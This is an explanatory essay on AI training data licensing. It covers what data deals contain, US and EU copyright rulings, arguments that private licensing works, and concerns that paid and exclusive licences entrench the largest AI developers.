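# How AI training data licensing affects market concentration and the supply of new human work

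## What is being licensed, and where the law stands

AI training data licensing is the sale of permission to use human-made work, such as books, news articles, songs and forum posts, to build AI models. AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, buy these licenses mostly from publishers, online platforms and record labels.

In July 2023 the Associated Press, an American news agency, agreed to let OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, use part of its text archive. Matthew Sag, a law professor, describes that agreement in ProMarket, the University of Chicago's competition-policy site, as the first in a series of media deals. Axel Springer, the Financial Times, News Corp, Condé Nast and Hearst have since signed with OpenAI, and Sag puts the total value of such deals in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

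Copyright gives the maker of a work a time-limited right to stop others from copying it. Lawmakers justify that right largely on the grounds that people will write, record and report more if they expect to be paid. Fees from AI developers might strengthen that incentive, but they might also just move money from one set of large companies to another, or set a price of entry that only the richest developers can afford. Much of the debate is therefore about who receives the fees and whether they pay for work that nobody would otherwise make.

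### What a "data deal" contains

The contracts that the press calls data deals can bundle several goods. One is a training licence, which is permission to use works to build or adjust a model. In training, a program takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words), predicts each next token, and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve the predictions. The developer has to copy the text to do this, and copyright controls copying.

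Access is a separate good that has value even where copyright plays no part. A newspaper may keep its articles behind a paywall, and a platform may offer its posts through an API, which lets other programs request data in an orderly format. According to Sag, a developer might pay for an API even when it could scrape the public site for free, because scraping programs break when the site's layout changes and approved access removes the risk of being sued for breaching the site's terms of service.

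A retrieval licence lets an AI product fetch, summarise or show works when it answers a user, a practice the industry also calls grounding. For many questions, chatbots now search the web and generate an answer from the pages they find. Sag thinks the copyright risk is greater in retrieval than in training, because the answers often contain short quotations or close paraphrase. Sag reads OpenAI's contracts with Axel Springer and News Corp as paying for access to paywalled articles and the right to deliver summaries of them in ChatGPT.

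Reddit, the discussion site, sells AI companies access to posts whose copyright it does not own. Users own the copyright and grant Reddit a broad, non-exclusive licence, which includes the right to pass the posts on for AI training. Under US law a non-exclusive licensee cannot sue for infringement, so Reddit could not have brought such a case against Google or OpenAI for copying the posts. Both companies pay Reddit anyway, because it controls access to the posts and can supply a reliable feed. The users who wrote the posts have no claim on the fee.

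Sag doubts that any known deal covers only the copyright licence for training, so a deal's headline sum is poor evidence of what that licence alone would cost.

### Stock, flow and four forms of licence

The stock is the work that already exists, and the flow is the new work that people make each year. When the Associated Press sold OpenAI the use of its archive in 2023, the fee was for reports its journalists had already filed, so it could not affect whether those reports were written. The agency might still spend the money on new reporting, and other publishers might produce more in the hope of a similar sale. A retrieval licence for current news is more closely tied to the flow, because the buyer wants new articles and has little reason to keep paying if they stop coming.

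Licences also differ in who has to agree to them.

| Form | How it works | Who sets the price | Can an owner stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licence | One owner and one user sign a contract | The two parties | Yes, by not signing |
| Voluntary collective licence | Owners join a collecting society, which licenses its members' works together and shares out the fees | The society and the user, sometimes with a court in reserve | Yes, by not joining |
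| Extended collective licence | A society that represents many owners in a field signs a deal, and the law extends it to owners who never joined | The society and the user, usually under public supervision | Yes, but the owner has to opt out |
| Statutory licence | The law itself gives users permission in return for a fee | A public body | No |

Nearly all AI deals so far have been direct. The best-known examples of the other forms come from music. ASCAP, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, sells blanket licences to radio stations and bars. A blanket licence covers everything in ASCAP's catalogue for one fee, however much the user plays. The Nordic countries have used extended collective licences in broadcasting since the 1960s. In the United States, a statutory licence created in 1909 lets anyone record a new version of a song already on the market, and a panel of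 federal judges now sets the rate. Each form further down the table requires less negotiation but gives the owner less control.

### Why one work is worth almost nothing

Leading language models train on trillions of tokens. Sag cites 15 trillion for Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and calculated with the law professor Peter Yu that The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce that much text. A novel of 100,000 tokens would be one part in 150 million of that corpus. If Meta had paid a billion dollars for the whole corpus and divided the money by length, the novel's owner would have received less than seven dollars.

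Even that figure probably overstates the novel's contribution. Adding data improves models at a diminishing rate, and most of what one book could teach a general model (grammar, common facts, the shape of a story) is also in thousands of others. If V(N) is the value of a model trained on the full corpus N, and V(N − i) is its value without work i, then the work's marginal value is V(N) − V(N − i). Sag puts this at approximately zero for any single book or post. But V(N) is very large, and a developer with no corpus has no model. The marginal values of all the works therefore add up to far less than V(N).

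This makes it hard to say what a fair price would be. A buyer will normally pay no more for a work than it adds, and one author's work adds little, so a developer can do without any single author but not without all of them. The price therefore depends on how many owners bargain as a group. A lone novelist has no leverage. Condé Nast has some, because it can offer Vogue, The New Yorker and Wired in one contract. A society that represented every author could in principle hold out for much of the value of the model. The works themselves don't determine which price between those extremes is right, so a rule on who may bargain together in effect regulates the price.

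Dividing the money would also be difficult. ASCAP can pay songwriters by use because it has data on what gets played. Sag argues that no reliable method can trace which works shaped a model's output or by how much, so a collecting society for language models would have little choice but to split its fund equally among everyone who ever posted online. Most shares would be smaller than the cost of sending them.

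Both problems are smaller outside general-purpose training. A retrieval system fetches particular pages, which its developer can log and count. A narrow tool may depend heavily on a small set of works, as in the only case on AI training that a US appeals court has decided.

### Fair use, and why a licensing market can count against it

In the United States, whether a developer needs a training licence depends on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith on another copyright dispute, lists the four factors courts weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. No factor is decisive. Judges assess the first by asking whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and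 does not simply replace the original.

Licensing deals matter to the fourth factor. A copier can hurt an owner by taking customers or by not paying a fee that others pay. Counting every unpaid fee as harm would abolish fair use, because no unlicensed copier has paid. US courts have tried to avoid this by counting lost fees only in markets that already exist or probably will. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a federal appeals court in New York ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers had by then set up a clearing house that sold permission to photocopy.

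When an AI developer pays one publisher for a license, other publishers can cite the deal as evidence that a market exists and argue that unpaid copying harms it. Sag counters that a few contracts with owners of large catalogues do not prove that anyone could license the millions of scattered works that make up most of a training corpus, because no one manages the rights to most of them.

### The American rulings

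Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative models, which produce new text or images, within days of each other in June 2025. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (Shimel, 2026) usefully describes both rulings, though Shimel runs a publishing company and openly wants AI firms to pay. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on lawfully acquired books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use. He refused to extend that protection to the millions of books that Anthropic had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries, a claim the company later settled for $1.5 billion. Because the case settled, no higher court will review his ruling on training.

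In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence. He thought better-prepared plaintiffs might win by showing market dilution, in which a model trained on books produces so many competing books that demand for human-written ones falls, even if no output copies any particular work. Of the theories before the courts, this one bears most directly on the supply of new human work.

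Neither judge accepted lost training fees as a harm in their own right. Alsup held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to the market for training licenses, and Chhabria excluded the fees because counting them would be circular.

A judge in Delaware had ruled the other way four months earlier, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The case concerned headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Westlaw, a legal research service, place above court opinions. Ross, a start-up, wanted to build a rival search engine, but Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, would not license its content to a competitor. Ross hired a contractor, whose staff wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and graded passages from court opinions. They drew on thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. Bibas (2025), revising an earlier opinion in the same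 case, found that the copying was not fair use. In a passage highlighted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the judge wrote on the fourth factor that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough".

The Third Circuit upheld the result on 29 September 2026, becoming the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that Ross had copied 2,243 original headnotes for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly with their owner. Ross's system returned only passages from public court opinions and generated no text of its own.

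Commentators disagree about how much the licensing market mattered to the appeal. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the decision as a general rule and reports that the judges described the market for licensing headnotes as developing rapidly. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, attributes the finding of market harm to the fact that Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Brinsa's reading fits better with the court's summary of its holding, which rests on direct competition and does not mention licence fees. If Brinsa is right, the ruling helps publishers only modestly against a general chatbot. The decision also does not bind the courts in California and New York, where the largest cases against AI developers began.

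Ross closed its platform in 2021, before the case was decided, and blamed the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Thomson Reuters, the incumbent, had refused Ross a licence and then trained its own AI search tool on the same headnotes. This is an early case of training rights deciding who could compete.

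The federal government has since taken the developers' side. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the consolidated suits by The New York Times and other publishers and authors against OpenAI. Such a statement gives a court the government's view without binding it. As Shimel recounts, the department's lawyers asked the court to consider separately how a developer obtained a work, what it did in training, and what its product puts out. They called the training step extraordinarily transformative and warned that limits on it would help China. They also argued that compulsory payment would favour the richest technology companies and pass money to established media groups. The case has not yet finally resolved the training question, and by October 2026 no US appeals court had ruled on a generative model.

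### The European rule

European law sets a fixed exception instead of weighing each case. Under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections to find patterns) unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners cannot override. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required companies offering general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training content.

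Developers can therefore use a work for free unless its owner opts out. An owner who opts out may still earn no fee, because one work adds so little to a general model that a developer can usually just leave it out. The opt-out gives real bargaining power to owners who control a great deal of material, or to many small owners who act together.

A German court has narrowed the mining exception. GEMA, the collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced almost word for word in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. The judges reasoned that the model's parameters must contain the lyrics if users could extract them so easily, and they treated that memorisation as a copy under copyright law. In the court's view, the exception covers copies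 that serve analysis, but not keeping the work itself inside the finished model. This was a first-instance judgment, open to appeal, and it does not affect training that memorises nothing.

### Four views of what licensing does

The law is unsettled, and there are four main positions on how licensing affects competition and new work. One is that private licensing already works, and that developers and owners will keep agreeing on prices if courts uphold the owners' rights. Critics worried about competition argue that paid licences entrench the largest AI firms, because a fee Google can easily afford can keep a start-up out of the market. Supporters of a regulated or collective licence want one payment on common terms, available to every developer and able to reach owners too small to bargain. The most sceptical position is that payment alone will not lead to new work, because much of the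 money pays for existing work and may never reach the people who would make more.

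## The case that private licensing already works

People who take this position want the state only to make copyright enforceable over AI training, and expect owners and developers to settle the rest by contract. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Jonathan Barnett, 2026) gives the fullest academic version. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, sees little reason for antitrust agencies to intervene in AI markets and thinks the likelier market failure is that creators go unpaid. *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (Matthew Stratton, 2025) makes the case for book publishers. Stratton is a former lawyer for their American trade association. *Written Testimony of Dr. Michael D. Smith* (2025) presents an economist's version to a US Senate subcommittee. Smith has studied digital piracy for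 25 years and has given evidence for the music publishers suing Anthropic. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Licensing* gives the view of copyright owners generally, who would collect the fees.

### From clear rights to new work

The reasoning follows the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if the law defines rights clearly and bargaining costs little, people will trade until a resource goes to its most valuable use. Suppose a magazine's archive would add $10 million to the value of a model, and licensing it would cost the magazine $2 million in lost subscriptions. Any fee between those sums leaves both sides better off, so they should sign. If the lost subscriptions came to $12 million, no fee would suit both, and the archive should stay out of the model. No regulator has to know either figure. Over many contracts, owners learn from the fees which kinds of work developers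 value, and they use the income to produce more of it.

Coase's argument doesn't by itself favour owners. If training were free for everyone, the developer in the first example would still train on the archive but wouldn't pay the magazine. In the second example, the magazine could pay the developer not to train on the archive. Whether training is free or licensed therefore affects who pays, but not how existing work is used.

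Owners therefore need a further reason to hold the right, and Barnett finds it in investment. Expensive work takes money to produce and years of practice to learn, and he expects people to fund less of it if developers can use it without paying. This is an argument about the flow of new work, and Barnett offers it as a prediction, without measurements. (When he quotes Coase, it is to warn regulators against designing markets from theory.)

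The argument assumes clear rights, which American law has not yet supplied. Smith told the senators that owners negotiate "with a gun held to their head" because a developer can threaten to use the work without paying. *Fair Use and Fair Price*, a law review article, describes the same threat as a benefit of fair use, since it lets users resist an owner's price. On either account, a developer will pay no more for permission than it expects to lose by proceeding without it. Current fees therefore reflect the likely outcome in court as well as the value of the work.

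Smith also thinks the law reduces the number of licensing deals. In a message disclosed in *Kadrey*, a Meta employee worried that licensing even one book would undermine the company's fair use defence. If Smith is right, a clear ruling for copyright owners would lead to more contracts at higher prices.

Private licensing might not work for books. According to court documents that the copyright blog Copyhype describes, Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and spent tens of millions of dollars on its own scanning project. If other courts follow Judge Alsup's ruling on lawfully acquired books, a developer can buy one copy of a novel and scan it, so the author can't charge much more for a training licence than the cost of buying and scanning that copy.

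### Counting the contracts

Stratton's main evidence is that a developer would need fairly few contracts to cover professional writing. The Association of American Publishers has about 110 members, and a contract with one large publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles. By comparison, Books3, a pirated collection that several developers reportedly used, contains roughly 190,000 books. For news, Stratton cites a count by employees of the publisher Ziff Davis, who found that fifteen media groups supplied 10% to 13% of the web addresses in three collections of training text. Those collections are small and built from pages that Reddit users had recommended, so the groups' share of an unfiltered web crawl is probably much lower.

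Stratton takes developers' own statements as proof that they can afford licences. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that a multi-billion-dollar company might be able to pay for training data, and Anthropic said that only the best-funded firms could. Both were warning that smaller firms could not, which is the competition objection to licensing. The cost also depends on who must be paid. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a paper on training models with openly licensed text, cites an estimate that paying everyone who wrote a model's training text would cost billions of dollars even at low wages.

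The number of licensing deals has grown. Stratton counted about fifty public deals in early 2025, and Smith cited more than seventy that July. In February 2026, Smith spoke of hundreds at a webinar that the Copyright Alliance helped sponsor. The National Press Foundation's *Navigating Copyright and the Future of Media in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the webinar. The Alliance puts the market at $2.5 billion and expects it to reach $30 billion within the decade, but it does not separate licensing for training from licensing for access or retrieval.

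Stratton also counts nearly 4,000 agreements in which Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, licenses articles from other news publishers for AI features in its own news database. The agreements are good evidence that an intermediary can sign up thousands of owners, but they aren't sales of training rights to model developers.

There is also disagreement about what the headline deals cover. Sag reads several of them as payment for access, while Smith, in the suit against Anthropic, pointed to press statements that the contracts permit training. Both can be right, because one contract can grant both access and permission to train. If these contracts do, developers will at least accept a training licence as part of a bundle.

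Barnett concedes that authors and small firms cannot afford to negotiate or sue individually. His answer is private collective licensing. Music has collecting societies, and from the late 1990s electronics companies formed patent pools, which license together the patents that a technical standard needs. US antitrust agencies reviewed the early pools in advance, and members could generally still license their patents on their own. Similar licences for AI have begun to appear. The Copyright Clearance Center, whose original business was selling permission to photocopy, added internal AI use to its annual business licence in 2024 and announced a training licence in March 2025. Created by Humans, a start-up working with the Authors Guild, lets book authors offer their rights to developers. Neither Barnett nor Stratton reports how many developers buy from these services, and Sag doubts that the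 Clearance Center has owners' authority to sell training rights.

### iTunes, Content ID and the end of Napster

The most persuasive part of the case is historical. In 2001 US courts ordered Napster, a service for swapping music files, to stop infringing, and it shut down. Two years later Apple opened the iTunes Store, which sold songs for 99 cents under licence from the major labels. The Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, another file-sharing company, in 2005. Smith argues that if those cases had gone the other way, Spotify and Netflix would probably not exist. Streaming now supplies most of the music industry's revenue, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

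Smith can also draw on a 2020 review of the academic literature on piracy that he and two colleagues wrote for the US Patent and Trademark Office. They concluded that piracy cuts creators' income, weakens the incentive to invest in new work, and recedes when governments act against it. But American recorded-music revenue kept falling for more than a decade after iTunes opened and grew again only once subscription streaming spread.

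YouTube, by contrast, won in court in 2010, when a federal judge rejected Viacom's claim over clips that users had uploaded, though an appeals court partly revived the case in 2012 and the companies later settled. YouTube had already built Content ID before the 2010 ruling. Copyright owners supply reference copies of songs or films, software compares every upload with them, and owners can block matching videos or collect the advertising money. Another ProMarket article describes such systems as part of a wider move by platforms from removing copied work to licensing it, and criticizes the filters for flagging lawful uses because they can't judge context. Barnett, writing in Bloomberg Law's *AI Ecosystem Poses IP Risk and Antitrust Considerations* (2024), takes the episode as proof that markets rebuild property rights even after courts weaken them, because studios and labels won't keep investing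 without a share of the revenue.

Even after YouTube's victory, US law obliged the site to take down infringing clips when owners complained, so owners could sell the right to leave a clip up. Content ID also works because an uploaded song is a recognisable copy of a particular recording, and viewers want that recording rather than a substitute. With a trained model, there is usually nothing comparable to match and count, and a developer that loses access to one newspaper can train on another.

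Blocking the programs that collect web pages is the nearest substitute for a takedown notice. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a one-click block in 2024 and made blocking the default for its clients in 2025. Barnett considers these tools second best to enforceable copyright and notes reports that some AI firms' programs got around them.

### Sag's objection on scale

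Sag accepts that large owners can sell to large developers, but he argues that no collection of such contracts could replace the open web as a source of training text. Few owners hold enough clearly owned work to be worth a negotiation, and their combined text would still be too little, as his 316,000-year estimate for The New York Times illustrates.

For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, Sag's estimate implies that the Times produces 47 million tokens a year, or about 130,000 a day. The Times says it publishes more than 250 original articles a day, according to the legal complaint reproduced in HackerNoon's *The Times v. Microsoft/OpenAI* (2023). At the usual rate of four tokens to three words, each article would be only about 390 words long, which looks too short. The Times published about 1.5 billion words over a recent 25-year period, or about 80 million tokens a year. At that rate, it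 would take about 190,000 years to produce the corpus. Sag's figure is therefore too high by a factor of nearly two, but this doesn't change his conclusion.

However, a developer would license the existing archive rather than wait for new articles, so the archive's size is the better test. If the Times had published at its recent rate since its founding in 1851, its archive would hold about 14 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Llama 3's corpus. A book publisher with 100,000 titles of 100,000 tokens each has 10 billion tokens. If all 110 members of the publishers' association had lists that long (most have far shorter ones), they could together offer 1.1 trillion tokens, about 7% of Llama 3's corpus.

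The objection also depends on whether a model needs that much text. *Common Corpus* (2025), another paper on open training data, reports that recent documented models trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. One of them, the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, trained on 36 trillion, about 3,000 times the amount that would make the best use of computing power for a model of its size, according to a well-known 2022 estimate. Developers have little reason to limit their use of text they get for free, so current volumes overstate how much a model needs.

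Experiments suggest that the mix of training text also matters. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), Norwegian researchers trained their main models on equal amounts of text, with and without material that publishers control. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve results on Norwegian tasks, though fiction seemed to make them worse. Norwegian has far less text online than English, so professional writing probably matters more for Norwegian models.

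*The Common Pile* tested the opposite case by training models only on public domain and openly licensed text. Its seven-billion-parameter models roughly matched Meta's Llama 2 at the same size. That performance was respectable in 2023 but is far below that of the leading models of 2026. Sag's claim concerns the leading models, and no one has yet built one from licensed and free text alone.

### Licensing only professional work

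Stratton replies that he wants licences only for the work of professionals, mainly publishers and news organisations, and takes no position on how to treat the rest of the internet. He says Sag and the developers are answering a demand he has not made, and points out that the developers' own complaints about licensing concern blog posts, forum threads and customer reviews. Sag shows that licences can't supply a whole corpus, but they could still cover a valuable part of it, as Stratton shows.

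But copyright law protects a forum post as fully as a novel. A general ruling that training requires permission would cover both and bring back the problem Sag describes. Fair use might let courts distinguish newspapers, which have a licensing market, from forum posts, which have hardly any. However, Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees even for books.

Stratton also quotes Meta's statement that training data is "highly substitutable", meaning that a model performs about as well without any one work. He welcomes this because no single owner can block a developer by refusing to sell, but it also keeps any single owner from charging much.

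The case for private licensing is stronger outside general training. Sag limits his argument to large language models, and Barnett said in the press foundation's webinar that music should be easy to license because a few companies own most of it. Licensing content for retrieval is promising too. *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026), a guest post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, compares training to an education and using content to answer users to professional practice, and predicts that only the second will bring in recurring revenue.

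### What would settle the argument

The best evidence for Barnett, Stratton and Smith would be a developer paying for permission to train on work it could already access lawfully for free. They would also need to show that fees reach authors without a large publisher behind them. Sag's side needs to show that a leading model loses little when its developer leaves out unlicensed professional writing, or that clearing the rights costs more than the writing adds. The cost argument is hard to sustain for big publishers, given Stratton's short list of counterparties. Developers can test how much those publishers' text adds to a leading model, but outsiders mostly can't.

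Fagan (2026), in a New York University law journal, proposes a test for when the law should provide a standard licence. The work must have demonstrable value for training, its owners must have good reason to withdraw it if nobody pays, and voluntary bargaining must have failed. Under this test, private contracts remain the rule until someone proves they don't work.

There is already evidence that owners are withholding work from AI developers. The *Common Pile* paper cites a sharp rise from mid-2023 in the number of websites that block AI companies' crawlers. These sites can still publish for human readers, though, so the rise is only weak evidence that anyone has stopped making new work.

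## The case that paid licences entrench the largest AI firms

Critics who worry about competition mostly accept that large owners and large developers can strike deals, but they are concerned about developers who can't afford to. Carrier and Slater (2025) argue in *Worried About AI Monopoly?* that a duty to license training data would add a cost of entry, which the leading companies are best able to absorb. Part of the cost is finding out whom to pay. No register lists the owner of every work, most books still in copyright are out of print, and older publishing contracts often leave unclear whether the author or the publisher controls the right to license training. The US Justice Department made a similar argument in its filing in the OpenAI cases.

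Critics describe several ways licences could protect incumbents. Early deals may change the law for everyone who comes later, one developer may buy exclusive use of an archive, and a company that controls search may get for free the content its rivals have to buy. All of these matter more if a licence costs the same for firms of every size.

### What a flat fee does to a small firm

OpenAI's licence from News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, reportedly costs $250 million over five years, a figure cited by the law professor Kristelia García. If every developer had to pay the same price for the same archive, the annual payment of $50 million would equal about 0.07% of sales for a developer with annual sales of $68 billion, and 50% for a start-up with sales of $100 million.

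| Fee | Developer with sales of $68 billion | Start-up with sales of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $50 million a year | About 0.07% of sales | 50% of sales |
| 2% of revenue | $1.36 billion | $2 million |

The flat fee and the percentage fee are equal for a firm with sales of $2.5 billion. Smaller firms pay less under the percentage fee, and larger firms pay less under the flat fee.

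The large developer would not agree to pay $1.36 billion for an archive it can license for $50 million. To raise the same $50 million from it, the percentage would have to be about 0.07%, and at that rate the start-up would owe about $74,000 a year. The owner ought to accept, since a second licence costs almost nothing to grant. But negotiating the contract could cost both sides more than $74,000 in lawyers' time, so a small developer can end up without a licence even though nobody set out to exclude it.

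Percentage fees also have problems. Fifty owners who each charged 2% would take all of a developer's revenue, so one percentage has to cover a whole pool of works, as it does when a music society licenses a radio station. Google and its licensors would have to agree on how much of its search revenue comes from AI. A percentage fee also raises the cost of each extra sale, and developers would pass some of that on to users, whereas a flat fee mainly affects who can enter the market.

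EFF, an American digital rights group, says licensing a whole training corpus at current prices would be too expensive for most would-be competitors. That is probably true, though those prices seem to cover access and retrieval as well as training.

### Anticompetitive acquiescence

By 2025 AI companies were defending more than forty lawsuits by claiming that they needed no permission to train on copyrighted work, while some of them were paying other copyright owners for that permission. In *Anticompetitive Acquiescence* (2025), the law professors Mark Lemley and Jacob Noti-Victor explain this by arguing that a company will sometimes accept a bad legal outcome because it hurts its competitors more.

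The argument depends on the fourth fair use factor, and on the chance that courts will count lost licence fees as market harm once a licensing market exists. There was no market for AI training licences when copyright owners began to sue in 2022. Each deal since then has helped to create one, and a judge in a later case may conclude that a new developer should have paid too. The early developers built their first models without paying, but an entrant has to pay before it starts, or train without a licence and rely on a weaker defence. Incumbents bear some of the cost as well, but they gain if it hurts their competitors more, a strategy that economists call raising rivals' costs.

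An incumbent that helps to defeat fair use also exposes itself to damages for its own past training. US law sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work that the owner registered in time. Lemley and Noti-Victor calculate that damages for a whole corpus could in theory reach trillions of dollars, though they think this essentially impossible because owners register so few works. They expect a large company to be able to pay for its past use and keep running its existing models. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books offers some support, since the company paid and kept operating, though the court had already ruled in its favour on training.

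Lemley and Noti-Victor draw a parallel with music streaming. For almost a decade the established services paid royalties for copying songs as well as for performing them, though they arguably owed only one of the two. When Congress made the extra payment compulsory in the Music Modernization Act of 2018, hardly anyone objected.

Lemley and Noti-Victor cite Google Books as an example of courts declining to favour licensing. Google scanned millions of library books to build a search tool, and authors and publishers sued. In 2011 a federal judge rejected a settlement that would have set up a licensing scheme, partly because it might have harmed competition. Google won on fair use in 2015, and the appeals court did not treat the possibility of licensing as a reason to rule against it. Lemley and Noti-Victor similarly want judges in the AI cases to give little weight to existing deals if they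 find training highly transformative, and to examine settlements for their effect on companies outside the case.

Lemley has an interest in the outcome. He represents Anthropic and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in some of the pending cases, and he has represented Meta in AI cases and Google in the books case. A rule that judges should disregard licensing deals would help all these companies in court. But the theory also reflects badly on them, since it suggests that the leading developers may be buying licences partly to hurt smaller ones.

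So far, rulings on generative models have not gone the way the theory describes. Lemley and Noti-Victor attribute the developers' two early victories partly to the absence of a licensing market when the suits began. But Judges Alsup and Chhabria rejected lost training fees as a matter of principle, so more deals would not have changed their minds. The Delaware ruling against Ross, however, counted a potential market for training data, and the theory would become much more plausible if other courts adopted that reasoning.

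A simpler explanation for the deals is that developers are buying things that fair use would not give them. Sag thinks they are mostly paying for paywalled articles, reliable feeds and the right to show summaries. Lemley and Noti-Victor concede that intent to harm rivals is hard to prove, and that a company may sign for ordinary reasons and regard the harm as a bonus. But their argument that courts should discount the deals does not require proof of intent, because a licence signed in good faith can still be used as evidence against the next developer.

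### Do owners sue small firms?

In July 2026 Shishene Jing, who investigated the AI industry while at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that a precedent burdens a small company only if somebody sues it, wins and collects. A copyright suit over training requires experts, access to training data and often years of preparation, and it costs about as much against a four-person start-up as against a company worth $100 billion. The start-up has usually spent its investors' money on computing power, so if it loses it will probably close, and the copyright owner will have paid for a long case and recovered almost nothing. A newspaper also looks like a bully when it sues a handful of engineers, whereas it looks like a victim when it sues Google.

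Jing's evidence is that almost all the defendants in the generative AI cases are rich companies or have rich backers. They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Anthropic, Stability AI, the image generator Midjourney and the music generators Suno and Udio. Small AI start-ups are far more numerous, but the major copyright owners have mostly left them alone. Jing finds the same pattern in patents. Research on companies that own patents only to enforce them has found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's cash holdings roughly doubles its odds of being sued. Some of these patent owners do target small businesses, but by sending out thousands of cheap form letters, which wouldn't work for a training case.

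Some cases don't fit Jing's arithmetic, however. Udio had announced only about $10 million in funding when the three major record groups sued it in June 2024, two months after its launch. Ross, the start-up that closed during its case with Thomson Reuters, isn't on the list because its system generated no text. Thomson Reuters had little hope of large damages, but it competed with Ross and benefited when Ross closed. Jing's arithmetic mainly covers the money and publicity a plaintiff can expect, so it underestimates the risk of lawsuits from owners who want to remove a competitor. Record labels may have the same motive for suing AI music firms.

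A start-up's immunity also lasts only while it is poor. Investors back a young company because they hope it will grow, and growth would make it worth suing. Jing considers whether a bad precedent could frighten investors even if no one sues the start-up. She answers that well-advised investors will know how rarely owners sue poor companies, and that the courts will set any precedent in cases against large ones. But investors who hope a start-up will become large also have to consider the legal risks that large companies face.

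Jing concedes that collecting societies could change her conclusion. A society representing thousands of owners could issue standard licences and file standard claims, which would make it cheap to pursue each additional small developer. The collective licence that some reformers propose to help start-ups could therefore also make it profitable to sue them.

### Exclusive deals

Jing thinks exclusive licences are a more lasting threat than precedent, and García makes the fullest case against them. As AI-generated text fills the web, models trained on it may get worse, a problem known as model collapse. Archives of human writing from before about 2022 therefore become more valuable. García argues that the largest developers are buying up these archives and building a "data moat", because a start-up can't match a nine-figure bid or offer a publisher early use of a leading AI product as part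 of the price.

García also describes a "digital enclosure loop". A streaming company attracts subscribers with exclusive films and collects data on what they watch. Its AI partner trains on both the films and the data, and uses the resulting model to improve recommendations, subtitles or the films themselves. Those improvements attract more subscribers, who supply more data. García presents this as a danger but gives no case in which all the steps have happened. The main example, Netflix's recommendation system, grew out of the company's own viewing data without any licence.

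The economist Christian Peukert predicts a "dual consolidation", in which a few large publishers sell to a few large AI firms. Licences bring fixed costs, because a company needs specialists to negotiate them, audit them and fit the material into its systems. A contract with an independent journalist, an artist or a small forum is therefore not worthwhile, even if their work is just as useful. With fewer AI firms left, users would pay more for AI and content owners would receive less for their licences. Peukert also expects people who feel excluded or cheated to contribute less or move their work behind paywalls, which would hurt developers who rely on the open web.

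Peukert uses a field experiment on news recommendations to support the claim that developers need a constant supply of new material. Personalised recommendations stopped increasing clicks after a day and a half without fresh data on what each reader had clicked. But the experiment measured how fast data about readers goes out of date, not how fast a language model gets worse without new articles. A language model probably gets worse much more slowly, except when users ask about current events.

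García and Peukert would both deal with the problem through licences that the law makes available to every developer. The case for such a remedy would be stronger if the present deals really were exclusive. García says that OpenAI has exclusive access to the archives of Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp, and that Amazon has a similar deal with The New York Times, but cites no contract terms. The public record contradicts much of this:

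- **Reddit** licensed its posts to Google in February 2024, three months before it announced its deal with OpenAI. Singh and Scott Morton, in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, an article on Google's power over publishers, list the Google contract among the few licences that Google has signed.
- **The Associated Press** signed with OpenAI in 2023 and agreed in January 2025 to supply news to Google's Gemini chatbot.
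- **News Corp** signed with OpenAI in May 2024. Two months later two of its subsidiaries wrote to Perplexity, an AI search company, offering to discuss a licence, according to the complaint they later filed against it.
- **The New York Times** has not published its 2025 contract with Amazon, so outsiders can't tell whether it is exclusive. The paper was suing OpenAI and Microsoft when it signed, which ruled out two of the most likely buyers for the time being.

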